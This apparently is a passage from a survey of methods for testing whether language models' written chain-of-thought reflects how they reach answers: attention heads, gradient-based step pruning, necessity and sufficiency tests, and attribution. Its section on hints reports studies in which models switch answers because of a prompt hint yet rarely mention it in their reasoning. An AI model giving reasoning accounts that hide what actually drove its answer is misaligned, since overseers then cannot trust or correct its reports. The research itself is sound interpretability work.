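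Receiver heads seem to matter to the model. On 32 problems, removing the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads, lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37.3%. Removing 256 heads lowered accuracy to 48.8% for receiver heads and 52.7% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the model needs these heads, that doesn't show that the most attended sentence is the most important one.

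Developers have found attention useful for choosing which steps to cut from a model's reasoning. *ATTNPO* (2026) scores steps using the attention head that best separates essential steps from redundant ones. On a set of competition problems, removing the 30% of steps with the lowest scores had little effect on the results, but removing the top 30% made them worse. *ThoughtFold* (2026) averages the attention from the answer to each step and considers cutting the steps with the least attention first. It treats attention as a practical proxy and doesn't assume that it explains every dependency. This is reasonable for cutting text, because developers can check whether the model still gets the answer right.

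### Finding steps the answer can do without

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) ranked reasoning steps using gradients instead of attention. They measured how sensitive the token probabilities in each step were to the embeddings of each earlier step. They kept the steps that influenced the answer directly or through other steps, then tried removing them one by one, starting with the least influential. A removal counted only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was fairly probable under the model.

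A better ranking should leave fewer steps. The table shows the share of steps left for five reasoning models on HARP, a set of mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the text-based ranking by reading the steps and judging their importance.

| Ranking | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 23.0% | 26.4% | 27.0% | 28.1% | 26.3% |
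| Random order | 26.2% | 29.7% | 29.2% | 32.1% | 24.1% |
| Gemini's judgement | 31.7% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 40.7% | 35.3% |

On HARP, gradients beat the random order for every model except OLMo, and on a second dataset they beat it for all five models, but never by more than four percentage points. Nikankin and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as consistently better. Gemini's order did worse than the random order for every model on both datasets. A step that looks important to a reader may therefore be one that the model can easily do without.

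*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines a step's importance as how much adding it raises the likelihood of the final answer. By this measure, relatively few steps had a clear effect.

Removing a step after the model has written all its reasoning can also fail to show that the step mattered. If the model writes "The boxes hold 4 pens" and later "So Tom has 4 pens," deleting the first sentence leaves the result in the second, even if the model needed the first sentence to find it. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shows that a model may need little of the text once the reasoning is written. Accuracy was still 83% after the researchers removed all natural language from the reasoning and shuffled its lines. Their evidence comes mainly from competition mathematics, where numbers and equations carry most of the information.

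One remedy is to change a step and remove everything after it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does, so that the model can't take the original result from later sentences.

### Random comparisons for reasoning steps

ICE, which compares the words an explanation selects with random words, can also be applied to reasoning steps. Basu and Chakraborty compared its results with ERASER-style scores in 120 configurations, covering ten commercial or open models, six tasks and two measures. The three frontier models mentioned in the paper's abstract were tested in a separate, preliminary experiment.

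Basu and Chakraborty report that ERASER-style scores and ICE disagreed on comprehensiveness in 44% of cases. That is 53 of the 120 configurations, so the figure seems to include sufficiency too. In 49 of the 53, the ERASER-style score was favorable and ICE's was not. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model sorting news by topic, for example, the comprehensiveness score was 0.96, but the win rate against random selections was only 36%. The rate of disagreement depends on their cutoffs, which were 0.5 for ERASER and 55% for ICE.

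The size of the unit also mattered in the preliminary experiment. On 50 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a necessity score of 0.13 for individual tokens and 0.80 for whole steps.

Basu and Chakraborty's *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) extends the tests to 16 models. They removed one sentence from a model's written reasoning, gave the model the rest and asked for a new answer. Necessity is how often the answer changed. They also gave the model each sentence alone, and sufficiency is how often it then gave the original answer.

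| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, mathematics | Sufficiency, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty draw two unreliable conclusions, that o4-mini genuinely reasons through its steps and that the reasoning of models like GPT-5.4 is mostly decorative.

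A model that gets the question again can solve it again, so its answer may stay the same whatever it did the first time. Several sentences may also contain the same evidence. Basu and Chakraborty's own experiment with artificial tasks gives some support to these explanations. Necessity for Claude Opus was 3% when a review had one clear cue and 35% when its cues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story".

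The figures for o4-mini have a different problem. The film reviews have only two possible labels, so even a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. o4-mini's sufficiency was 1.6%, so most of its replies were probably not valid labels, perhaps because they were empty or in the wrong format. If the test counted such replies as changed answers, they would also inflate necessity. Shuffling the sentences changed o4-mini's answer on 91% of the reviews, which is hard to explain otherwise.

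The result for Kimi-K2.5 raises the same suspicion. Basu and Chakraborty report that under three different prompts, the model got 0% of the film reviews right when it had to answer without reasoning, and they conclude that it can't do the task that way. But a model that couldn't do the task would still get about half the reviews right by guessing.

Their claim that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the steps matter therefore needs better evidence. They also classified one model, Grok-4, partly by its behavior, because its developer had not disclosed how it was trained.

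### Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Researchers can also test written reasoning by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches from B to C, the hint changed the answer, and researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions it. The model might leave out the hint and only explain why C is correct.

Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases, and a 2026 study by Young, in which 12 open-weight models had faithfulness rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. These ranges are too far apart for one general figure, and the rate probably depends on the model, the hint and what counts as mentioning it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without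 reasoning training, but the only hints tested were ones that appealed to the user's opinion, on one set of exam questions.

Attribution could help find an influence that the model's written reasoning leaves out. Suppose the prompt contains a hint that the answer is C. Because the hint is part of the prompt, it can receive credit even if the model never mentions it. Much of that credit may be indirect, because the hint leads the model to write an argument for C, which leads to the answer. A method that explained only the final answer would probably credit the argument. Tracing credit through the written steps could lead back to the hint, and removing the hint and having the model reason again would confirm its effect.

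The output probability is of little use for explaining multi-step reasoning, because once the model has written "so the answer must be C", it will give C a probability near one whether a sound argument or a hint in the prompt led it there. Calibration tests avoid this problem by sampling many complete solutions.

### Finding the text and finding the procedure

Researchers may know which text mattered without knowing what the model did with it. In the example about Tom's pens, the model could have multiplied 2 by 2 or added 2 and 2. Integrated gradients can give both numbers equal credit in either case, since different functions can have the same attributions. Attention weights might show that a head collected information from both numbers, but not which operation followed. CAGE would pass the credit back to the same sentence in both cases.

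Changing the prompt can distinguish multiplication from addition. If Tom has 3 boxes with 2 pens in each, a model that multiplies will get 6 and a model that adds will get 5. Many such changes can rule out many wrong procedures, but they can't show how the model carries out the multiplication. That requires experiments on the model's internal computation, like those that identified circuits.

A model's written reasoning may affect its answer without showing how the model computed each step. If the model writes "2 × 2 = 4" and then answers "4", the sentence may be the reason for the answer. Changing the sentence to "2 × 2 = 5" and checking whether the answer changes could show this. But the sentence doesn't show how the model produced the first "4". A model's description of its procedure can also be wrong, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 was.

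*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) proposes checking whether each prediction depends on the earlier steps that the text implies it depends on. A close match would be good evidence that the model used those steps, but it could have used them differently from how it wrote. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares the probability of a response with what it would be if one prompt token were unknown. The paper explicitly limits the method to the distribution of text and makes no claim about the model's decision process.
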